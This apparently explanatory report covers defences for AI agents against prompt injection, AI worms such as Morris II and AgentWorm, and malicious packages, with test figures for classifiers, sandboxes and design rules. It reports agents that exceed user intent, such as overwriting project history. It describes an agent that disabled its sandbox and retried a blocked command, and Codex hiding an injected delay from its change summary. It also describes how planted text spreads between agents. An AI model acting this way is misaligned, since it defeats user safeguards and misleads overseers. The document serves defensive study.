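The check mainly blocks actions that destroy data, send it outside the user's trusted systems, weaken security settings or run code from strangers. Anthropic tested an early version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data:

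| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic chose the configuration in the second row, giving up some security for fewer interruptions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that false alarms are independent. After a false alarm, the agent usually makes one more attempt and the task continues.

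The 17% is less certain than the other figures because it rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

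Later tests gave better results, though they don't all show that the check was responsible. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models in July 2026. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But with approval prompts bypassed and no check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only about once in 1,100 attempts, so the check could have made almost no difference.

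In the same test, the comparison is clearer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when it used OpenAI's own automatic review. This suggests that an automatic reviewer can help a good deal when the model is easier to mislead. Anthropic commissioned this test too, and the attackers prepared their texts in advance using an older Claude model.

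Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode in organisations submit about 25% more code changes for review. This could be a gain in functionality, or busier programmers may be more likely to adopt auto mode. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has a similar weakness, because users choose the mode themselves, perhaps according to how risky the work is.

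On his blog page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the controlled study. He wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such check could recognise a malicious package when the project's ordinary-looking setup instructions call for it.

### Counting the approvals an agent needs

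A system can keep the human reviewer but ask for approval less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, proposes measuring how much an agent can do without asking. The study's agents use information-flow control, which lets the software clear many actions itself and require a person's approval only for those that break a rule.

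Let v be the number of actions in a task that the rules can't clear. The study defines two measures:

- approval load = the sum of v over all completed tasks
- TCR@k = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose Maria gives her assistant five tasks. It fails at one and completes the others with 0, 0, 1 and 3 approvals. Its approval load is 4, its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 60% and its TCR@3 is 80%.

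These measures change how strict rules compare with having none. Most tests allow the defended agent no approvals and compare it with an unprotected agent that never has to ask. In a product, an agent without such rules often has to ask before every action that could do harm. Kolluri and colleagues compared agents on that basis, using AgentDojo and OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025:

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed without approval |
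|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a rule is broken | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

All four completed about the same share of tasks when they could ask for approval as often as they needed. The rules that looked burdensome in the earlier comparisons therefore save work for users who would otherwise have to approve every action.

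FIDES, an information-flow system discussed earlier, hides untrusted text from the planning model behind placeholders. The model can pass a placeholder to a tool without reading the text. If it does read the text, the system treats everything the model does afterwards as untrusted. Prudentia, the new agent in the study, is built on FIDES and takes these rules into account when it plans. It handles Maria's request to do what Tom asks in his email as follows.

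1. The model sees the rule that applies to each tool, so it knows which actions will need approval once it has read untrusted text.
2. Before opening Tom's email, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it expects to take.
3. It then chooses whether to open the email as untrusted text or to ask Maria to endorse it. Endorsing means that she vouches for the contents, and the system then treats them as trusted.

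If the email contained ten jobs, the assistant could ask Maria to endorse the email once and then do all ten. Without the endorsement, she would have to approve each job separately. If she only wanted a summary, the assistant could open the email as untrusted text without asking her to approve anything.

With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with an approval load of 19.2, while FIDES completed 75.7% with an approval load of 36.8. That is about one approval for every four completed tasks with Prudentia and one for every two with FIDES. Real users would see more approval requests than this, because the measure leaves out failed tasks, in which the agents often kept attempting actions that the rules didn't allow.

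The study also assumes the person stops every attack that reaches a prompt. Anthropic's 13.6% figure makes this doubtful. A person who receives one question instead of ten may read it more carefully, as the compliance budget would suggest, but the study didn't test this with real people. Endorsement also makes a single mistake more serious. If Maria vouches for an email but overlooks a planted sentence in it, the rules no longer protect her from that sentence.

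WASP, the study's other test, uses a web-browsing agent on imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Across four OpenAI models, the ordinary agent was diverted by planted text in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases and needed an average of 1 to 3.65 approvals per task. Prudentia resisted every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. With o4-mini on Reddit, completion rose from 36.1% to 63.9% because the planted text no longer distracted the agent. But the user's task was always to post a comment or vote for a post, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text, so the result doesn't apply to a request like Maria's, where the assistant must read Tom's email to learn what to do.

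### Sandboxes

Asking about each command is also unnecessary if the command can't reach anything valuable. A sandbox is a confined environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that sets two limits through the computer's operating system:

- The agent can change files in the project folder but not elsewhere.
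- It can connect only to approved internet addresses, and the software asks the user about any new one.

The limits also apply to every program that the agent starts. File and network limits are both needed because an agent with free network access could send out any password it can read, and one that could change system files might remove the network limit.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The company doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how many tasks failed inside it. Its later article on auto mode describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain. Someone has to configure each new ability, and any job that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer requires an exception to the sandbox's restrictions.

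Each exception to an agent's restrictions brings back some of the risk. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any outbound network access can leak whatever it can read, and that an agent allowed to edit a project can damage it. For the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic therefore keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, and a separate program attaches them only after checking what the agent is trying to send.

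A sandbox suits programming because much of the work takes place in one folder, where the programmer can inspect the result before using it. It would help Maria much less because her assistant has to read her mailbox and write to other people. The sandbox would have to allow both, and the stranger needs nothing else to get the invoices.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If the assistant can't be both unattended and fully equipped, its owner has to decide which ability to restrict. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

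- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information to the outside

An attacker needs all three, so removing any one prevents the theft. Willison prefers this to filters that catch, say, 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying until they find one of the other 5%. Elsewhere he says the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove without making the system much less useful.

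Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule with broader categories, much like the combination that Parkinson and colleagues' permission budget refuses. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
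- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Category C includes deleting a file or making a payment, which Willison's list covers only when the action also carries data to the attacker.

Meta's own main example is an email assistant much like Maria's. Her choices would be these:

| Property restricted | What the assistant may still do | What Maria loses |
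|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail from trusted senders and reply freely | Help with enquiries from new customers |
| B | Answer messages without access to her mailbox or files | The delivery date that Tom asked for |
| C | Read and search everything, write drafts, and send to trusted recipients | Unattended replies to everyone else |

Restricting B is hardly possible for an email assistant, since incoming mail is private. Restricting A would suit a firm that hears mostly from the same few people, but a building firm needs to hear from new customers. Maria loses the least by restricting C. She still gets every search and every draft, and she reads each message to a new address before it goes out. She may read them properly if there are five a day, but 80 a day would bring back approval fatigue. Meta lists a user who blindly confirms a warning as one way its rule can fail.

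### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT mainly closes the way out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February for organisations whose staff face an unusually high risk of attack, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI says that most users don't need it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help article for the feature, lists what changes:

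| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be missing or out of date |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Images | None from the web, and ordinary answers may show none; uploading and generating them still work |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis, but users can upload them |
| Code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor | No network access |
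| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protection |
| Connected apps, managed workplaces | The administrator chooses |
| Memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |

Even a request for a web page can carry stolen information in its address. If ChatGPT reads only OpenAI's stored copy of the page, no request reaches the attacker's server. Loading images from the web is risky for the same reason.

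Ordinary software enforces these limits, so no planted text can override them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the feature, particularly for this reason. He also infers from the feature's existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful in this mode. That would matter little to a lawyer who uploads contracts for summaries, but a market researcher who needs today's prices would lose most of the product. Users can switch the mode off for a single conversation, which makes it less disruptive but also allows the kind of workaround that Claude Code's users adopted.

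OpenAI doesn't promise complete protection. Planted text in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and data may still escape through apps that an administrator has left on. The mode doesn't affect Codex's network access. Neither the announcement nor the help article gives an attack success rate, a task completion rate or a count of interruptions, so outsiders know which features are missing but not how much security the mode adds.

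### Where the two rules forbid too much or too little

Both rules can forbid harmless work if an owner treats each ability as either present or absent. Answering Tom takes all three abilities, so a strict reading would require Maria's approval, even though a reply that can go only to Tom can't deliver the invoices to the stranger. Meta's version allows for this by letting the assistant write to trusted recipients without approval. The owner then needs a dependable list of them, and a rule like ROPE's could supply one for each task.

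Meta also allows an agent to browse the web and then open private systems, provided that it loses its ability to communicate for the rest of the session when it makes the switch. Maria's assistant could compare tile prices online and then check them against her private budget, but it couldn't then email the supplier. A new session would restore that ability, but the assistant would start without anything it had read in the old one. Meta acknowledges that background agents will be hard to fit into its rule, because nobody is there to approve their actions.

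In other cases the rules allow too much. Suppose Maria's assistant can read invoices and make payments but can't send messages. An impostor's invoice could lead it to pay the wrong account without revealing any private data, so the lethal trifecta doesn't cover this. The Rule of Two would require Maria to approve the payment, because the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to a bank account and can move money.

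The Rule of Two also leaves a gap, because it permits an agent to read untrusted text and change things as long as it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that such an agent can still do harm. For example, if the building firm had a public booking assistant with no access to its mail or accounts, planted text could still make the assistant fill the calendar with false appointments. He adds that an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple.

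Neither rule stops planted text from misleading Maria herself, as in the earlier example of the supplier's false bank account. Misinformation could do severe harm to a firm that pays large invoices, although Meta describes it as a less severe consequence. Meta also says that following its rule is not enough by itself.

Both rules also count only the abilities the owner has given the agent, so they don't cover a malicious skill, whose code may be able to do things Maria has switched off in the assistant.

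## How much must be given up to stop an AI worm or a malicious package?

An AI worm spreads only if its text works on one assistant after another, so a defender can end an outbreak without stopping every attack. A malicious package that steals a user's passwords does its full damage on the first computer that installs it. Limiting what assistants send can therefore do much to contain a worm, while protection against malicious packages depends on which packages an agent may install and how soon after their release.

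### Morris II, a laboratory worm for email assistants

In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented Morris II in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They named this AI worm after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. (Stav Cohen is not the Fred Cohen who proved the theorem about viruses.) The researchers built two email assistants. One stored incoming mail and searched it when writing replies, so planted text could stay in storage until a later message caused the assistant to retrieve it. The other let the model's output decide what to do with each email, such as forwarding it, so planted text could spread as soon as it arrived. The researchers ran both on virtual machines on their laptops, with models including Gemini Pro and GPT-4, and attacked no public service.

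A revised version of the paper concentrates on the assistant that stores mail. Cohen and colleagues list four conditions for the worm to spread this way:

- The assistant accepts messages from other people.
- It automatically adds new messages to its store.
- It exchanges messages with other people's assistants of the same kind.
- It uses stored messages to write the ones it sends.

Maria's assistant meets all four if the people she writes to have similar assistants.

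To measure the spread, Cohen and colleagues used real emails from 20 employees of Enron, a failed American energy company. Each employee's store held 100 of these emails plus the planted one. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote emails from a subject line, by expanding a short draft, and by answering a received message, with 1,000 trials of each. When the model had 20 stored emails as background, about 20% of the answers and expanded drafts contained both a copy of the planted text and some private information. The researchers conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line.

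That estimate depends on the small size of the stores. Twenty emails are about a fifth of each store, so picking 20 at random would also have retrieved the planted one about 20% of the time. In a store of 10,000 emails, it would do so only 0.2% of the time. A planted email on a subject the victim often discusses would come up more often than chance, so the rate for a real mailbox is hard to guess.

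The evidence that models keep copying the text is stronger. The researchers passed the text along chains of 20 simulated employees, assuming at each step that the search had found it. The model copied the text and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model received. In a comparison of models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the text and leaked data almost every time at the twentieth step, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 64% of the time.

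The worm could not control where an email went, so the private information went to the victim's correspondents rather than the attacker. Some of that information was also false. When the planted text was written to extract only email addresses, 26% to 37% of the addresses in the output did not appear in the stored emails that the model had received.

The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), estimates faster spread, with each assistant infecting 20 others within one to three days. This is also a laboratory result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an August review, concludes that Morris II shows such a worm is feasible but doesn't show that one has spread through public email systems.

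### A guardrail that looks for copying

A worm of this kind has to reproduce its own text, and Cohen and colleagues' guardrail, the Virtual Donkey, uses this to detect it.

1. The assistant retrieves some stored emails and writes a new one.
2. The guardrail compares the wording of the new email with each of the emails the model received, using three standard measures of overlap.
3. A small statistical model turns the highest value of each measure into a probability that the new email contains a worm.
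4. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail warns the user, who decides whether to send the email.

The guardrail needs no second language model, so it adds little delay or expense. On 3,000 test emails, about half of which contained the worm, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless emails. The researchers obtained the 1.5% by choosing a threshold that still caught every worm. At the default threshold, it also caught them all but flagged 2.8% of harmless emails. Since worms are rare, almost all of its warnings in ordinary use would be false.

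They then tested the guardrail on other material and reported the AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen worm email higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was at least 0.99 for worms with other harmful purposes and at least 0.96 for worms with different wording. On Hillary Clinton's published emails, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the measures of overlap. An organisation would therefore probably have to adjust the guardrail to its own email. Cohen and colleagues did not test attacks revised to evade the guardrail, and they acknowledge that it might fail against them.

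The guardrail may block legitimate emails that copy earlier ones. If Maria asks her assistant to send a customer the full text of last month's safety notice, the new email will closely match a stored one, as a worm's would. The harmless test emails were ordinary replies, which seldom reproduce a whole message, so the 1.5% false-positive rate may be too low an estimate for an office that often quotes contracts or instructions. The guardrail also isn't designed to catch planted text that leaks Maria's data without copying itself.

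### AgentWorm and agents that rewrite their own instructions

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, a free agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer, where it can execute commands, edit files and join group chats with people and other agents. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites the paper under its earlier title, *ClawWorm*.

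OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in text files, which it loads at the start of every session and can edit. Planted text in one of these files returns after each restart. In 90 follow-up trials, no agent removed it over five restarts.

Zhang and colleagues ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent wrote the planted text into its instructions, carried out a harmful action after a restart and then passed the text on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5, with DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super in between. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, which raised Kimi-K2.5's rate from 22% to 40%. The researchers expect slower spread in real group chats, because those contain other messages and people who may notice something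 odd.

The cheapest defence they tried was a written warning in the agent's instructions. With four of the models, the success rate without a warning was 65%. General advice to be careful lowered it to 55%, and the most specific warning, which told the agent not to change its own instruction files at a stranger's request, lowered it to 37%. OpenClaw's built-in controls gave a clearer result:

| Protection | Text enters the instructions | Harmful action runs | Agent passes the text on |
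|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| List of permitted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The list allowed only a few commands, such as displaying a file. It prevented the harmful actions in the test but hardly slowed the worm, because the agent edits its instructions and sends messages without using the command line. An owner might see no damage while the agent infected others. The list would also stop the agent from running a programmer's tests or downloading a file.

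The sandbox worked because it discarded every change to the instruction files when the session ended. It discards legitimate changes too, so an owner who wants the agent to remember a new rule has to edit the file by hand. The researchers counted infections but not the ordinary tasks the agents could still complete, so the full loss of functionality is unknown. They also checked for spread in a fresh session, so the 0% result doesn't rule out an agent passing on a message while reading it.

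Few owners seem to accept these losses. Zhang and colleagues found 50 published OpenClaw settings files from active installations or backups of earlier ones. None turned on the sandbox or restricted commands, though people who publish their settings may not be typical. The time needed to approve commands may be one reason. One owner reported that it took him 20 to 30 minutes a day, and he went back to an older version.

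### Five links in the chain

Both worms depend on the same sequence of events, which a defender can interrupt at any point. The table uses Maria's assistant as the example.

| Link | A protection | What Maria loses |
|---|---|---|
| The text enters | Accept mail only from known senders | Automatic help with new customers |
| The software stores or retrieves it | Store only mail that she sent or answered | Facts from messages she never answered |
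| The model copies it into its output | Flag output that closely matches a stored email | Some honest quotations, or time spent checking them |
| The software sends the output | Save drafts and let her send them | Unattended replies |
| It reaches another susceptible system | Keep other people's assistants from acting on unrequested mail | Automatic exchanges between firms, such as confirming a delivery |

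Cohen and colleagues recognise that storing less mail makes an assistant less useful and less accurate. A list of known senders also works less well against a worm than against a stranger's email. If Tom's assistant becomes infected, the next copy comes from Tom, whom Maria's assistant already trusts. The list may block the attacker's original email but let in every copy that Maria's customers pass on.

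The same links exist outside email. Brodt and colleagues describe AgentHopper, a demonstration in which text spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories, which both stored and transmitted it. To break the sending link, a developer would have to stop the assistant from publishing changes to shared code without approval.

### How much restriction ends an outbreak

The average number of further infections that each infection causes is called the reproduction number, R. For a worm that travels in messages,

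R = messages sent × share that reach susceptible assistants × share of those that pass the text on

The following figures are invented. Suppose an infected assistant automatically sends 10 messages, 20% of them reach susceptible assistants, and 80% of those pass the text on:

R = 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6

One infection leads to 1.6 more, those lead to 2.56, and the tenth round adds about 110. If every assistant sends only five messages automatically, R is 0.8. One infection then leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, and the outbreak dies out. The expected total, including the original infection, is

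1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

An outbreak dies out when R is below 1. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White used the mathematics of infectious disease to establish a similar threshold for computer viruses in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991). They concluded that an imperfect defence can still prevent widespread infection if it keeps the infection rate below a critical value.

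In this example, removing more than 37.5% of the spread is enough to end the outbreak, and several small restrictions can achieve that together. If a limit on sending removes 20% of the messages and a guardrail stops a quarter of the remaining copies, R falls to 1.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.96. The outbreak would then end, though slowly, and owners could keep most automatic replies.

Holding a message for approval reduces R only if someone then refuses to send it. In Anthropic's controlled study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users refused infected emails at the same rate, holding five of the ten messages would lower R only from 1.6 to about 1.49. Users might refuse infected emails more often, because a block of strange text in an email may be easier to notice than a dangerous command.

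Averages can also mislead, because some accounts send far more messages than others. With the same percentages, an assistant that sends a newsletter to 500 people would cause 80 infections. Fred Cohen found in the 1980s that a few users did most of the sharing. Limiting such users may slow a worm more than limiting everyone, with less inconvenience.

Zhang and colleagues modelled a worm outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent meets five others per round. Owners clean some of the infected agents in each round, but cleaned agents can be reinfected.

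- If owners clean 5% of infected agents per round, the infected share settles at 95% to 97%, depending on the model.
- If owners clean half of them per round, it settles at 37% to 58%.
- If owners clean half of them and each agent meets only one other per round, the outbreak dies out at the average success rate of 63%.

The number of meetings is assumed, not measured, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But they suggest that quick cleaning works much better when agents also have fewer contacts. Limiting contacts means giving up the busy group chat, which is one reason people run such agents.

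### The first victim's data

A restriction that ends an outbreak may do little for the person whose assistant receives the original email. Suppose each message from Maria's infected assistant has a 20% chance of containing private data, about the rate in the Morris II test, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one message leaks something is

- with 10 automatic messages: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%
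- with 5 automatic messages: 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Halving the messages makes a growing outbreak shrink, but Maria's data will probably still leak. To protect her, the assistant would have to lose access to private mail or stop sending anything unattended, and both restrictions, discussed earlier, remove more functionality.

An attacker can also make up for weak spread by sending more emails at the start. If the original message infects 1,000 assistants directly and R is 0.8, the expected total is 5,000 infections. Stopping all further spread would prevent 4,000 of these, but not the first 1,000.

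A sending limit therefore mostly benefits other people. Maria gives up some automatic replies, and her customers and suppliers avoid infection. If only her firm accepts the limit, R for the whole network hardly changes. A company that runs the same assistant for millions of users is better placed to set such a limit, because it can lower R for all of them at once.

### A text file that led to a malicious package

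AI worms can spread through malicious skills. In the AgentWorm trials, planted text succeeded 51% of the time through a web page, 55% through a direct message and 82% through a skill that an infected agent recommended to others. Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack through skills on Hermes Agent, which scans new skills. The scanner blocked all the original versions, but revised versions passed, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model.

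Planted text can also lead an agent to an ordinary software package, as in a case Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates the firm's report to 22 October. The planted instruction file, AGENTS.md, was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user clicking anything. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but an agent can read a text file and act on it with no such check.

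According to Help Net Security, Codex changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, ran the attacker's command. The researchers' own file for Claude Code redirected the agent's traffic to a server they controlled, which gave them the user's login token.

Forever Security's main advice is not to start a coding agent in the Downloads folder. This takes little effort, since users can first move the files they need elsewhere, but it means changing a habit. About half of the firm's customers run an agent there at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that they had started Claude Code from that folder more than 1,300 times.

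The firm also advises users to read any instruction file they didn't write, including those in newly copied projects. This is harder to keep up. The planted file was 13 kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 words, and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Many projects contain legitimate files of this kind, and an agent that ignored them all would work less well.

Several coding tools ask the developer whether to trust a project folder before an agent can work in it fully. Gal Weizman of Forever Security thinks this gives no protection, because "not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable" and people just accept the prompt. He said this to Help Net Security in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), after Anthropic and Microsoft cited the trust prompt when declining his reports of other flaws. He has a stake in the argument, but it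 is consistent with the evidence on approval fatigue.

A package can also plant the text file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated project in which a malicious library wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and didn't mention it in its summary of the changes. OpenAI replied that this adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised package, which can already run code. NVIDIA recommends monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes and fixing the exact version of each package. Fixing the version prevents unnoticed changes to the package, but it also delays security updates until someone chooses a newer version.

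### Two other ways in

The package in the AGENTS.md case, function-color, had gone unnoticed on npm for about two years, but other malicious software has been public for only days or hours.

ZDNet Korea's *AI에 파일 다 지워라"…아마존 Q 확장 기능, 해커에 뚫렸다* reports on an attack on Amazon Q Developer, an extension that adds Amazon's coding assistant to the VS Code editor. An attacker added instructions to the official extension for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Microsoft's marketplace distributed the altered extension from 19 to 21 July 2025. Amazon replaced it with a clean version, 1.85, and said no customers were harmed. According to press reports, the attacker meant the code as a warning and deliberately made it not work. The malicious change had the same title as an earlier legitimate one, and some observers thought a human reviewer would have caught it.

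In 2026, researchers examined files that websites publish to help AI agents read their contents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that on 120 of 6,214 websites, these files referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that only reported their own installation. Within an hour, they received a report from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, who said that agents and the people supervising them accept a vendor's documentation as true.

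### Allow-lists, waiting periods and sandboxed installation

An allow-list names the packages that an agent may install and blocks all others. A waiting period blocks any version that has been public for less than a set time, such as a week. Sandboxed installation lets the agent install any package, but only inside a sandbox that holds none of the user's passwords or other files. The table shows how each would probably have worked in the three cases, judging from the published dates and descriptions.

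| Protection | Amazon Q extension | function-color | Newly registered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of publishers | Fails, because Amazon is a trusted publisher | Works if its publisher is not on the list | Works unless the list trusts every name in a vendor's documentation |
| Allow-list of exact versions | Works if the reviewer notices the change | Works unless someone approved it before its discovery | Works unless someone approves the new package |
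| One-week wait | Works, because Amazon replaced it within days | Fails, because the package was about two years old | Works for the first week |
| Sandboxed installation | Protects files outside the sandbox, but not cloud resources the assistant can reach | Protects passwords and files outside the sandbox | Protects passwords and files outside the sandbox |

An allow-list takes away the most freedom. A programmer who discovers a useful package in the middle of a task has to stop until someone approves it, and an agent can't try several packages to see which works best. Approving a publisher is quicker than approving every version, but it would have let the malicious Amazon extension through. For a firm that uses the same 50 packages every year, even a strict list may be little trouble after the initial work of writing it.

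A waiting period blocks no update permanently and needs no reviewer, but it delays urgent security updates as long as trivial changes such as a new colour scheme. Suppose a firm installs 300 updates a year, six of which fix flaws that attackers are already using. A one-week wait would leave the firm open to known attacks for seven days per flaw, or 42 days in total.

The firm could exempt urgent updates from the delay. But if the publisher alone decides what is urgent, an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account can label a malicious version as a security fix. A safer exemption requires confirmation from another source, such as an independent security notice or the firm's own staff. This might reduce the delay from a week to a few hours, but someone has to be available to check the update.

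Waiting also depends on other people finding the problem in time. If every firm waited a week, no customer would notice a problem during that week, so detection would depend on researchers and automated scanners. They can find malicious code without reports from victims, as Liu and colleagues did when they searched for malicious skills. But a harmful package can also outlast any wait that programmers would tolerate, as function-color did when it stayed on npm for two years.

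An allow-list of exact versions also delays urgent updates until the reviewer approves them. Sandboxed installation doesn't have to delay them, so a programmer can try a security fix on the day it appears. But the software may need access outside the sandbox to do its real job. An updated payment program needs access to real payments, and a coding assistant for Amazon's cloud is of limited use if it can't reach the user's cloud account. Once the owner grants this access, malicious code in the package has it too.

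The sandbox also has to cover the right files. One that keeps the agent from writing outside its project folder would have blocked Codex's change to the settings for the whole computer, but it might not have blocked the change to Claude Code's settings. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* passes on advice to look for such changes in a settings file inside the project, where the agent normally has permission to write. Making that file read-only would prevent such changes, but the developer would then have to make legitimate ones by hand.

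Finally, the agent must not be able to turn the sandbox off. In Forever Security's test of the coding tool Cursor, the sandbox blocked a harmful command that the user had approved, and the agent then disabled the sandbox and tried again without being told to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026. An agent that can't disable its sandbox will sometimes get stuck on a legitimate installation that needs more access than the sandbox allows, and the developer will have to grant an exception.

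## How far can defenders trust the published results?

Nearly all published measurements of these protections come from simulated inboxes, shops and bank accounts, and from attacks that researchers wrote in advance. A defender who relies on them assumes that real work resembles the test tasks and that real attackers resemble the test attackers. Several studies from 2026 tested these assumptions by making the tasks less predictable or by letting the attacks adapt. In these studies, many protections prevented more useful work than in earlier tests, and many stopped fewer attacks.

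### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

Most tasks in AgentDojo are predictable. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it starts. As mentioned earlier, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require planning during the work. The test therefore understates how much a fixed plan reduces functionality when work is less predictable.

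AgentDojo also contains few instructions in outside text that the agent should follow, whereas real websites have many. Suppose Maria's assistant is ordering roof tiles online and, to finish the order, must follow an instruction on the shop's page to enter a code that the shop just emailed to her. A filter that deletes every instruction in outside text would do well in AgentDojo but would make this order impossible.

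Li and colleagues built a test, AgentDyn, around such cases. It has 60 user tasks in three settings (shopping, GitHub and daily life) and 28 attacker goals. Pairing the tasks with the goals from the same setting gives 560 attack cases. In every task the agent has to plan as it goes and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. The tasks average 7.1 tool calls, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent chooses from about 33 tools instead of 20.

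These results are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, except those for Meta-SecAlign, a separate model that Meta's researchers trained from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
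| Meta-SecAlign (trained model) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL (fixed plan and policies) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent (permissions for each task) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (plan with checker) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

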